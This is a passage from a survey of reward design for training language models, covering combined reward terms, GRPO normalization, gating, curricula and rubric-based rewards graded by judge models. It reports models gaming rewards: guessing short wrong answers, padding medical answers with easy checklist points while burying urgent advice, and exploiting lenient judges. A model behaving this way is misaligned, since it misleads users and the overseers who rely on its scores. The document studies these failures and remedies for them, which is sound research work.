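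Constraints and strict priority usually apply to averages over many answers. With a constraint, the goal might be the shortest answers that keep accuracy at 80% or more. Under this constraint, accuracy above 80% adds no value, and no amount of brevity makes up for falling below it. With strict priority, the more accurate policy always ranks higher, and brevity only breaks ties. Since two policies rarely have exactly the same accuracy, brevity hardly ever matters.

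Designers therefore tend to approximate strict priority, and the approximation can go wrong. *EvoIdeator* (2026) describes a reward for scientific ideas based on a checklist of five main and four secondary items. An idea that meets at least four main items earns one point for each main item it meets. Any other idea earns one point for each item it meets, main or secondary. By this formula, an idea that meets all five main items earns 5, while one that meets only three main items and all four secondary items earns 7.

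Per-term normalization rescales each term by how much it varies among the answers to the same prompt, then adds the results. This treats typical differences in each term as equally important, so the relative weights of the original terms change from prompt to prompt.

### Whether one number is enough

The reward hypothesis, proposed by Richard Sutton, holds that every goal can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out when this is true. They describe a goal as preferences between histories, which are records of everything the agent observes and does, and between lotteries over histories. They prove that a reward based only on the latest step, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five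 axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The person can compare any two options, if only to call them equally good | Balancing justice and mercy when the two cannot be compared |
| Transitivity | Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | Preferences that run in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third one does not change which is better | A limit on average risk |
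| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B | Strict priority for safety |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step | Greeting a guest at the door or at the table, but not both |

The third axiom is the least obvious. Suppose a taxi should save as much time as possible while keeping its average risk at 1 or below. The fast route saves 10 minutes at a risk of 2, and the slow route saves 4 minutes at no risk, so the taxi should take the slow one. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the taxi drives at all. The fast route then saves 5 minutes on average at an average risk of 1, which is within the limit, and the slow route saves only 2 minutes. The preference has reversed, although the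 coin toss has nothing to do with which route is better. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constraints can violate both independence and continuity.

The first four axioms are enough if the reward may depend on the whole history. The fifth is about memory, and designers can often avoid the restriction by giving the agent more information. For example, an agent that remembers greeting the guest at the door can have a simple reward for what it does at the table. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) gives efficient algorithms that check whether a reward without memory can express a given task and, if so, construct one.

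Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a stricter conclusion in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. If a goal ranks policies by their expected returns on several terms, a single Markovian reward can reproduce the whole ranking only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of those returns. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes constraints, giving one term strict priority over another, and maximizing whichever term is doing worst. The result depends on including policies that act randomly. With a finite list of policies, a large enough weight on the higher-priority term has the same effect as strict priority.

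Reproducing a whole ranking is also a demanding standard. Skalse and Abate note that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is the best policy under some reward. They want the full ranking because training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy.

Critics argue that agents should receive several rewards and keep them separate. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues reply to Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, who had proposed that maximizing reward is enough to produce intelligence and that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues object that weighted sums miss some good compromises. For example, suppose a delivery robot can take one route that scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, another that scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, or a compromise that scores 4 for each. If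 the weights add up to 1, the compromise always totals 4 and at least one of the other routes totals 5 or more, so no weighting selects the compromise.

This argument is good against weighted sums but weaker against single rewards. A reward equal to the lower of the two scores on each trip would select the compromise. The gate also produces an ordinary single reward, since it combines each answer's scores before any averaging. Skalse and Abate's theorem does not rule out rewards like these.

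Vamplew and colleagues also argue on practical grounds that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when people change their priorities and, when something goes wrong, can report which trade-off it made. They argue from biology that the relative value of food and water depends on how hungry or thirsty an animal is. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) concedes that a single reward can handle this if the state includes hunger and thirst, but argues that an organism has to keep several conditions within limits rather than maximize a total.

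*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a proof by Miura that some tasks cannot be expressed even with a list of separate rewards. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether people's goals satisfy the axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means giving up goals whose parts are incomparable or incommensurable. Standard training methods require a single number anyway, and even one that expresses the right trade-off can make training go wrong.

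### Terms on different scales

GRPO usually subtracts the group's average reward from an answer's reward, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, which sets the size of the update. When the reward is a sum of terms, the term that varies most has the most influence on the advantage.

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) derive how a reward term's standard deviation affects its correlation with the advantage. If two uncorrelated terms have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98, so the first has almost no effect on training. Normalizing each term before adding them makes both correlations about 0.71.

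In one experiment, a Llama model was trained to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. When the two rewards were simply added together, the model avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese. One of its outputs was a simple English paraphrase, which scored 0.99 for readability. A separate language model preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 36% of the time. When each reward was normalized separately, this rose to 69%.

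In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found another problem with adding the terms before normalizing. Suppose a group contains two answers and the reward has two terms, each 0 or 1. If one answer satisfies neither term, the other gets an advantage of 0.71 whether it satisfies one term or both, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. If each term is normalized first, the second answer gets 0.71 for satisfying one term and 1.41 for both. When they trained a small model to use software tools, normalizing each term first raised its average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and the share of answers in the right format from 76% to 81%.

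Normalizing the terms saves the designer from matching their scales by hand, but it also removes any extra importance the designer meant to give a term through a larger scale. Liu and colleagues therefore apply weights after normalizing. Neither normalizing nor weighting makes a hard term easier to satisfy. In their mathematics experiments, the model maximized the easier reward first with or without per-term normalization.

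### How an easy term displaces the main one

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues show that combining rewards can defeat the main goal even when each reward is sound. Their model has a primary term, such as correctness, and an auxiliary term, such as brevity. The agent can do nothing useful, take an action that favours the auxiliary term, or take one that favours the primary term.

The last two actions each satisfy both terms with the same probability η, called compatibility. Otherwise, the auxiliary-favouring action always satisfies the auxiliary term, while the primary-favouring action satisfies the primary term only with probability ρ, the primary success rate. If it fails, it earns nothing.

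When η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9, the auxiliary-favouring action always satisfies the auxiliary term and satisfies the primary term 10% of the time. The primary-favouring action satisfies the primary term 91% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91) and the auxiliary term 10% of the time.

| Reward | Auxiliary-favouring action | Primary-favouring action |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| True reward, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.829 |
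| Gate | 0.10 | 0.505 |

The plain sum favours the wrong action even though the main task succeeds 91% of the time. The theorem covers every symmetric rule, meaning one that gives the same result when the two terms are swapped. The rule must also give a higher reward for one satisfied term than for none, and never lower the reward when an answer satisfies an additional term. If η and ρ are both below 1, the average GRPO update leads to the auxiliary-favouring action from any starting policy.

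To see why, set aside the cases in which an action satisfies both terms, since these are equally likely and pay the same for both actions. In the remaining cases, the auxiliary-favouring action always gets the payment for one term, and the primary-favouring action gets the same payment only with probability ρ. The difference in expected reward is

(1 − η)(1 − ρ) × (payment for one term − payment for none),

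which is 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09 in the example. An answer's advantage never falls when its own reward rises, so the auxiliary-favouring action also has the higher expected advantage, whatever the agent's current policy is.

The failure can take a while to appear, so early results can make training look successful. In one calculation, the agent starts by choosing the useless action half the time, the primary-favouring one 45% of the time and the auxiliary-favouring one 5% of the time. At first, it chooses the primary-favouring action more often because that action is much better than the useless one, and the true reward rises. The agent then shifts to the auxiliary-favouring action, choosing it 99% of the time after about 10,000 updates, and the true reward falls towards 0.19.

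Choosing the auxiliary-favouring action is a mistake only if the designer values the primary term more than the auxiliary one, because the plain sum picks the right action when the designer values both equally. If the true weights are w_P and w_A, this choice lowers the true reward when ρ × w_P is greater than w_A.

### Why smaller weights are unreliable

The weights of 0.9 and 0.1 rank the two actions correctly, but training on them with GRPO can erase their effect on hard problems. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong and one of them is short. The short answer gets a reward of 0.1 and the others get 0. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the short answer has an advantage of about 2.65, the same as if the weight on brevity were 1 or 0.001. The model therefore learns to give short wrong answers to problems it can't yet solve.

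Li and colleagues compared the rules by training two sizes of the Qwen3 model on mathematics problems. In one setting, the auxiliary term rewarded answers shorter than 200 tokens (word fragments). In the other, it rewarded negative final answers, although only about 5% of the problems have a negative solution. This second reward imitated a flaw in a grader. The table gives pass@4, the share of new problems that a model solves at least once in four attempts.

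| Training reward | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answers, 1.7B | Negative answers, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Plain sum | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Constraint | 0.140 | 0.222 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| Per-term normalization | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
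| Both required | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Gate | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

The weights that worked on the 4B model when the flaw favoured negative answers failed completely on the 1.7B model. Li and colleagues tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the smaller model. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with nearly all answers negative. With the brevity reward, the 0.9 and 0.1 weighting failed at both sizes. A designer therefore could not rely on weights tuned on one model size to work on another.

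In the brevity setting, most of the failed models produced answers of about nine tokens, just long enough for a guess. Rewarding only answers that were both correct and short also failed, even though it gave no reward for short wrong answers. This is probably because it gave no reward for long correct answers either, so the model was never rewarded for working through a problem at length before learning to be concise.

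Per-term normalization looks worse in these results than in those of Ichihara and of Liu, perhaps because the tasks differ. Normalization corrects for terms that vary by different amounts, but the problem here is that one term is much easier to satisfy. The 200-token limit was also severe, since models trained only for correctness used more than 300 tokens on average. The theorem does not cover normalization. In Li and colleagues' three-action model, with the same starting policy, normalization also led to the action that favours the auxiliary term when η was 0.1, but kept the action that favours the primary term when η was 0.2.

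### Paying for the secondary term only after success

Li and colleagues call their remedy Trust-Anchored Gating. With two terms, it gives a reward of

R_P × (1 + λR_A) / (1 + λ),

where R_P is the primary term, R_A is the auxiliary term and λ sets the size of the bonus. With λ at 1, a correct long answer earns 0.5 and a correct short one earns 1. A wrong answer earns 0, so brevity alone can never give it a positive advantage. The second theorem in the paper proves that the average GRPO update now leads to the primary-favouring action from any starting policy. This holds for every λ above 0, as long as ρ is above 0 and η is below 1.

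On Qwen3-4B with the brevity reward, gating achieved a pass@4 of 0.581, compared with 0.220 for addition. Training on correctness alone did slightly better, at 0.634, but its answers averaged 310 tokens, compared with 175 for gating. Gating also worked when the models wrote programs and the auxiliary term rewarded speed. The 4B model's pass@4 stayed at about 0.59, and the average running time of its programs fell from 486 to 434 milliseconds. With addition, its pass@4 dropped to 0.35.

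Liu and colleagues tested the same kind of gate with a looser limit of 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a set of competition problems, they compared a separate length reward with one given only for correct answers, both with per-term normalization. Accuracy was 53.1% with the separate reward and 57.7% with the gate, while the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Before training, that share was 85.6%. Halving the weight on the separate length reward barely changed how often answers were too long. With the gate, changing the weight had a more predictable effect.

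The full method also chooses which term to treat as primary. It trains a copy of the model on each term alone for 300 steps and picks the term that changes the model least. Learning a shortcut, such as always guessing, should require a large change because the original model almost never does it. Li and colleagues measure the change on text that the trained copy writes, because the original model's text would hardly ever contain the shortcut. This test picked correctness in every setting they tried. For the Qwen models, training on the auxiliary term caused between 2.8 and 23 times as much change as training on correctness.

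However, a small change does not prove that a term reflects what people want, and the test adds a short training run for every term. The method also needs one term that clearly deserves priority. The theorems cover only two terms, each 0 or 1, and the auxiliary rewards in the experiments were artificial. A gate also passes on any error in its main term, so a model that can pass the correctness check with a wrong answer can get the bonus too. If the model almost never succeeds at the main task, the gate gives it no partial credit to learn from.

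### Starting with a simple reward

Another approach keeps the sum but introduces its terms in stages. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024) divide a robot's reward into a base reward for the task and a constraint reward for how the robot should behave, such as moving smoothly. The constraint reward is a weighted term in the sum, not a hard constraint. An agent that trains on both from the start may learn to satisfy the constraints by standing still and never learn the task. The researchers therefore train the agent on the base reward first and then switch to the full reward.

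The agent has an actor network, which chooses actions, and a critic network, which estimates their return. Training switches to the second stage automatically when the actor's loss stays below a threshold for a set number of steps. In effect, the critic's return estimates for the actor's choices must have been high for some time. The agent stores both rewards for each step, so it can reuse early experience after the switch.

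Freitag and colleagues tested this on 15 simulated control tasks, adding a penalty for large actions, and on a simulated mobile robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while driving smoothly, at a given speed and close to a planned path. When the constraint reward had a weight of 0, the two stages were identical, and performance was similar with and without the curriculum. At a weight of 1, agents trained with the curriculum earned at least as much base reward as those trained without it on nearly all the control tasks. Agents trained without it often failed to learn tasks such as spinning an object with a finger or making a simulated cheetah run. The curriculum made little difference where small actions already helped with the task, or where the agent couldn't learn the task even without constraints. On the mobile robot, it raised success rates most when the constraints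 had large weights.

The benefit came mainly from what the networks learned in the first stage. Resetting them at the switch removed much of the gain, while deleting the stored experience had little effect. Freitag and colleagues compared switching times in three tasks. The automatic switch did at least as well as switching at a fixed time, but every fixed time they tried also beat having no curriculum.

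The threshold still needs tuning, and some agents got worse at the task after the switch. All the tests were in simulation. Freitag and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which Pathare and colleagues found a three-stage reward curriculum largely ineffective. A later method, in *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026), raises the weight of the extra terms gradually after the switch to avoid abruptly disrupting the agent's estimates of return.

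A curriculum changes how the agent reaches a policy but not the final reward. It can help when the policy that maximises the full reward is good but the agent would otherwise miss it, and it is unreliable when the full reward favours the wrong behaviour. In Li and colleagues' model, an agent trained on a plain sum eventually chooses the auxiliary-favouring action, even if it starts out almost always choosing the primary-favouring one. Training on correctness first would only delay this, although the delay could be longer than the training run.

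## Rewards made of written criteria

These experiments could use correctness as the main term in the reward because a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but no program can check whether medical advice is good. For tasks like this, developers increasingly use a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to one particular prompt. A second language model, called the judge, checks whether an answer meets each criterion, and a formula turns the results into a reward.

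A rubric is easier to inspect than a reward model that returns one score for overall quality, because anyone can read which criteria an answer met. A rubric can also contain dozens of criteria. Each added criterion may close a gap that the model being trained would otherwise exploit, but the judge can also misapply it, and it gives the model another way to earn reward.

### From a checklist to a number

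Suppose a parent writes that their two-month-old has a fever, and the rubric for grading the answer has five criteria. The last has a negative weight because it describes something the answer should avoid.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the baby needs to see a doctor today | 4 | yes | no |
| Recommends fluids | 2 | no | yes |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 2 | no | yes |
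| Recommends light clothing | 2 | no | yes |
| Recommends aspirin, which is dangerous for children | −2 | no | no |
| Reward | | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The rewards follow a formula from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). A positive criterion adds its weight if the answer meets it, and a negative one adds the absolute value of its weight if the answer avoids it. Dividing the sum by the total of the absolute weights gives a reward between 0 and 1. The short answer gets (4 + 2)/12, and the long one gets (2 + 2 + 2 + 2)/12. Training would therefore favour the long answer, although it leaves out the most important piece of advice.

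It is not clear how many criteria are best. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained four versions of a model on rubrics that differed only in size. Larger rubrics steadily improved performance on tasks that required searching for information, while shorter, more focused ones worked better for reasoning tasks. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), recent work suggests that the judge also matters, since small judges may need more precise criteria while larger ones can work with coarser criteria.

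### When the judge gives credit too easily

Mahmoud and colleagues studied what happens when the judge is unreliable. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three stronger models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, graded the same answers by the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training. On the model's medical answers before this training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria and the strong judge on 92%.

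The researchers then measured how much of the model's progress was real. Every 25 training steps, they collected the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members reject. This rate probably understates the problem, because it leaves out any criterion that even one lenient panel member accepts.

| Training judge | Exploitation rate in medicine | Exploitation rate in science |
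|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | between 15% and 21%, no upward trend | between 19% and 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of medical training with the weak judge, the panel considered about two thirds of the newly earned credit undeserved. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The researchers also tested the 7-billion-parameter models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak judge did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

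The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases, a criterion had several parts and the judge gave credit for meeting only some of them. In 35%, the judge read something into the answer that it did not state. In the rest, the judge accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting criteria that have several parts might prevent some of these errors, but it would also give the model more separate items to earn credit for.

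Three powerful judges are expensive to run, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that doesn't need them. They have the model write an answer after seeing the rubric, then compare how likely it is to write that answer with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks as the model learns to do what the rubric asks without being shown it. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The weak judge's score gave no such warning, because it kept rising until about the end of training.

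### What the criteria leave out

A better judge cannot penalize a fault that no criterion covers. When panel members compared answers using the medical rubrics, they preferred the answers of the model trained with the strong judge to those of the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

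Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that this happens because rubrics mostly list what to include. They classified almost 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. In the rubrics that physicians wrote for HealthBench, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%. An expert can list the facts a good answer should contain, but can hardly list every way an answer might mislead or ramble.

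The model's behaviour fits this explanation. During training, the share of presence criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. But this evidence is correlational. The researchers did not train on a rebalanced rubric to see whether the problem went away, and they ran each setting only once.

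### When criteria can make up for one another

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers another explanation, that the main fault is adding up the verdicts. The study trained Qwen3 models on medical rubrics and measured their coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's case-specific rubrics, which resemble the rubrics used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states clearly that the user needs emergency care.

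Training on summed criteria raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion was that the advice to see a doctor should not be buried in the text.

When a reward adds up scores for separate criteria, each criterion is worth a fixed number of points however hard it is to meet. A reminder to drink fluids takes the model almost no effort, while judging how urgent a case is takes clinical reasoning that it may lack. The model therefore collects the easy points, much as the theorem on symmetric rules predicts for two terms.

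The researchers' remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out an emergency and deciding what to do next. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, which describes something that fails the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. A language model writes these groups once, before training.

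Grouping changes which improvements raise the reward most. Suppose the five criteria about the feverish baby form one group, and the model recommends a doctor 10% of the time but satisfies each of the other four criteria 90% of the time, independently. If it starts recommending a doctor 20% of the time, its expected reward rises by 0.033 under the sum and by 0.066 under grouping. If it instead starts recommending fluids every time, its expected reward rises by 0.017 under the sum and by 0.007 under grouping. The gain from the important advice is therefore twice the gain from the easy advice under the sum, and nine times under grouping.

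The table shows results for the model with 4 billion parameters.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, with half the maximum answer length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Sum, with critical criteria weighted three times as much | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in groups, with unchanged wording | 33.8 | 34.9 |
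| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Sum, plus a general criterion about appropriateness | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric, plus the same general criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 |

Shorter answers and better weights hardly helped. A penalty for moving away from the original model restored most of the lost appropriateness, but only when it was strong enough to prevent most of the learning. Grouping the criteria without rewording them restored about a third of the lost appropriateness.

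The results are stronger evidence against rewarding each criterion separately than for ProRubric itself. Asking the judge to read the whole checklist and give one score from 1 to 10 worked just as well as ProRubric, and this result held with an 8-billion-parameter model. ProRubric had a clearer advantage in science, where the criteria require things like derivations: it recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, while the simpler changes recovered at most 3.2.

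Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation also has some support. Adding a single criterion, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, helped almost as much as grouping did. Using both helped more than either alone, so the rubrics' problems probably include both missing criteria and bad arithmetic.

None of these rewards brought the model back to its original appropriateness. ProRubric still adds up its groups, so extra material can still raise the reward, and the model trained with it wrote answers averaging 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. Ordinary fine-tuning did better on appropriateness. It trained the model to imitate example answers from the rubric collection, each chosen as the best of six by rubric score. This raised appropriateness to 66.3 with about the same coverage as ProRubric, but accuracy on medical exam questions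 fell by 5.7 points. This suggests that a rubric can be good enough for choosing between a few answers but still unsafe to optimize for hundreds of steps.

The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded appropriateness in all these comparisons. On cases that physicians had also graded, its agreement with them was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician, so it is an imperfect but reasonable substitute for physician grading.

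### Testing a reward by editing answers

A designer can find some of these problems before training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them in specific ways and recorded how the reward changed. The table gives the changes in points out of 100.

| Edit | Sum of criteria | Grouped, unchanged wording | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
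| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a risky and unnecessary test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Paraphrasing an answer should not change its score, so changes of about one point are noise. When the criteria are summed, adding a name to the answer raises the score by 7.3 points, and deleting the most important advice lowers it by about one. An answer with both changes therefore scores higher than the original. Recommending an unnecessary and risky test does not lower the score, because no criterion forbids it.

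ProRubric substantially penalizes the unnecessary test, but deleting the key advice still lowers the score by only 2.2 points. One likely reason is that many of the original answers already failed the group of criteria containing that advice, so deleting it could not lower their scores further.

The researchers ran part of the test in other domains. Adding correct material that nobody had asked for raised the summed reward in every domain, including by 10.8 points in science, 18.9 in writing and 22.7 in medicine. Naming an item raised it by 7.3 points in medicine but had no effect in science. Medicine, where both methods worked, also had the largest drop in appropriateness during training. Its score on a set of general criteria fell by 28.9 points, compared with 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue. In writing, appropriateness improved by 16.0 points even though extra material raised the reward,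 and the researchers do not know why.

The test is easy to run and works on any reward that can score an edited answer. Its main limitation is that someone has to think of the edits. These edits imitate what trained models were already known to do, so the test could miss a new kind of exploit.

### Changing the criteria from step to step

A rubric normally stays the same throughout training, so a model can keep using any trick that raises its score. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) saw the effect of this when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with about 30 criteria each. They tested it every 20 steps on new prompts with new rubrics. The score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The same rise and fall occurs when models are trained with learned reward models.

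Their remedy is to ignore a random part of the rubric at each step, such as half the criteria, while keeping at least three. All the model's answers to a prompt in one step get the same shortened rubric so that their rewards are comparable. The selection is different the next time the prompt comes up.

Randomly dropping half the criteria does not change which answer scores better on average, but it makes some leads less dependable. Suppose one answer leads its group by four points because of a single heavily weighted criterion, and another leads by one point on each of four criteria. After half the criteria are dropped, both lead by two points on average, but the first answer's lead is always zero or four, while the second's is usually between one and three. The reward for a trick that satisfies a single criterion is therefore noisier than the reward for a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues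 offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

Random dropping works less well when criteria repeat each other. One medical rubric, about an elbow injury in young children, has three criteria about the injury becoming rare in older children, including one that requires a separate section headed "Upper Age Limit". If each criterion is dropped half the time, all three disappear together only one time in eight. A second version of the method, block dropout, groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or drops each group as a whole, so all three disappear together half the time.

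The table gives the stronger judge's score on new prompts, averaged over the last 200 of 600 training steps.

| Model size | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 30% | Medicine, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

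Dropping half the criteria did not improve the smallest model's performance in medicine. Dropping 60% made the 8B model perform slightly worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. The opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria that best separate the answers in a group, lowered the score to 27.0, perhaps because it concentrated the reward on the criteria the model was learning to game.

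Block dropout beat ordinary dropout in all six combinations of subject and model size, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. However, most settings had only one training run. The exception was the 4B model in medicine with 50% ordinary dropout, whose two runs scored 26.2 and 23.1. The lower score is no better than training without dropout, and block dropout's 2.8-point advantage is measured against it. The small gains in medicine could therefore be due to chance, but the gains of 6 or 7 points in science are less likely to be.

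Dropout mostly slows the decline that follows the peak. In medicine, the 8B model's best score was about 31% with or without it, so a designer who has a stronger judge to pick when to stop training would gain little from dropout there. In science, the 8B model's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 without dropout.

### Repairing a rubric before training

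A rubric can also be tested for loopholes before it is used to train a model. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to write a poor answer that meets every criterion and another to confirm that the answer has a serious defect. A third model then revises the rubric to catch the defect. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses reward and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are still intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds and stops early after several rounds without an accepted change.

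One example is a question about the capital of France. The original rubric checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that says Paris is in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric adds a check for this error.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics written directly by a language model picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 77.1% for RubricArmor's and 74.0% for the best competing method. RubricArmor's accuracy was only 71.7%, barely better than with no repair, when the attacking model described possible defects instead of writing actual bad answers.

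The repaired rubrics are hardly longer than the originals. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose from 4.36 to 4.66, while accuracy improved by more than ten points. Choosing and wording the criteria well improved accuracy with little need to add more.

Better rubrics also produced better models. The researchers trained three models on rubrics from several methods and compared the results on five measures. RubricArmor came first in 13 of the 15 cases, but the gains varied a lot. On a comparison that corrects for answer length, a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 15.6% to 24.3%, while a stronger 4-billion-parameter model improved from 40.0% to 42.4%.

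These results are only indirect evidence of less reward hacking, because the researchers did not measure an exploitation rate during training. The attacking model may also miss tricks that a model would find over hundreds of training steps. Each rubric takes many calls to a language model, and a mistake by the model that confirms defects can end up in the rubric.

### A few principles instead of many rules

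All these methods keep a detailed rubric for each prompt. The alternative is to give the judge a few general principles and let it work out the details. Anthropic's constitutional AI was an early test of this idea. A language model compares pairs of answers according to written principles, and its choices then train a reward model.

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of writing the principles. The specific version targeted five traits, including stated desires for power and self-preservation, with four principles for each. The general version was, roughly, to do what is best for humanity. The researchers trained 175-billion-parameter reward models on each version and tested them on choosing between harmless and risky answers.

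The general principle worked almost as well as the specific ones on the targeted traits. A reward model based on it also recognized ordinary harmful answers better than one trained on human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. A chatbot trained on the general principle was nearly as helpful and harmless as one trained with the standard, more detailed constitution, and was less likely to say that it wanted power. Only large models generalized this way. The specific principles still gave finer control over particular harms. The tests covered what models said about themselves, which may differ from what they would do.

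A short principle works because the judge model already contains a lot of information about what people consider good. The designer therefore gives up some control over what the principle means. Kundu and colleagues consider it a significant drawback that a short constitution leaves important moral questions to an opaque model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the model takes the meaning of a phrase like "good for humanity" from its training data, and may favour views common in that data in ways that are hard to notice before release.

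Some methods fall between using one principle and using a long list. *C3AI* (2025) used a statistical method to choose 15 of 58 principles from Anthropic's constitution and trained a model on the shorter list. Four of the 15 concern cultural sensitivity, so even a selected list can be repetitive. Kundu and colleagues instead drew one of several principles at random for each comparison, because earlier work had found that this gave more robust reward models than using the same principle every time. Rubric dropout relies on a similar idea.

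OpenAI has recently moved towards general principles in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. An earlier version was meant to cover every reason for refusing a request and had a section on style and formatting, according to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. In October 2026, the company reorganized the document around five values. The foundation is being faithful to what people intend, and the other four are minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover.

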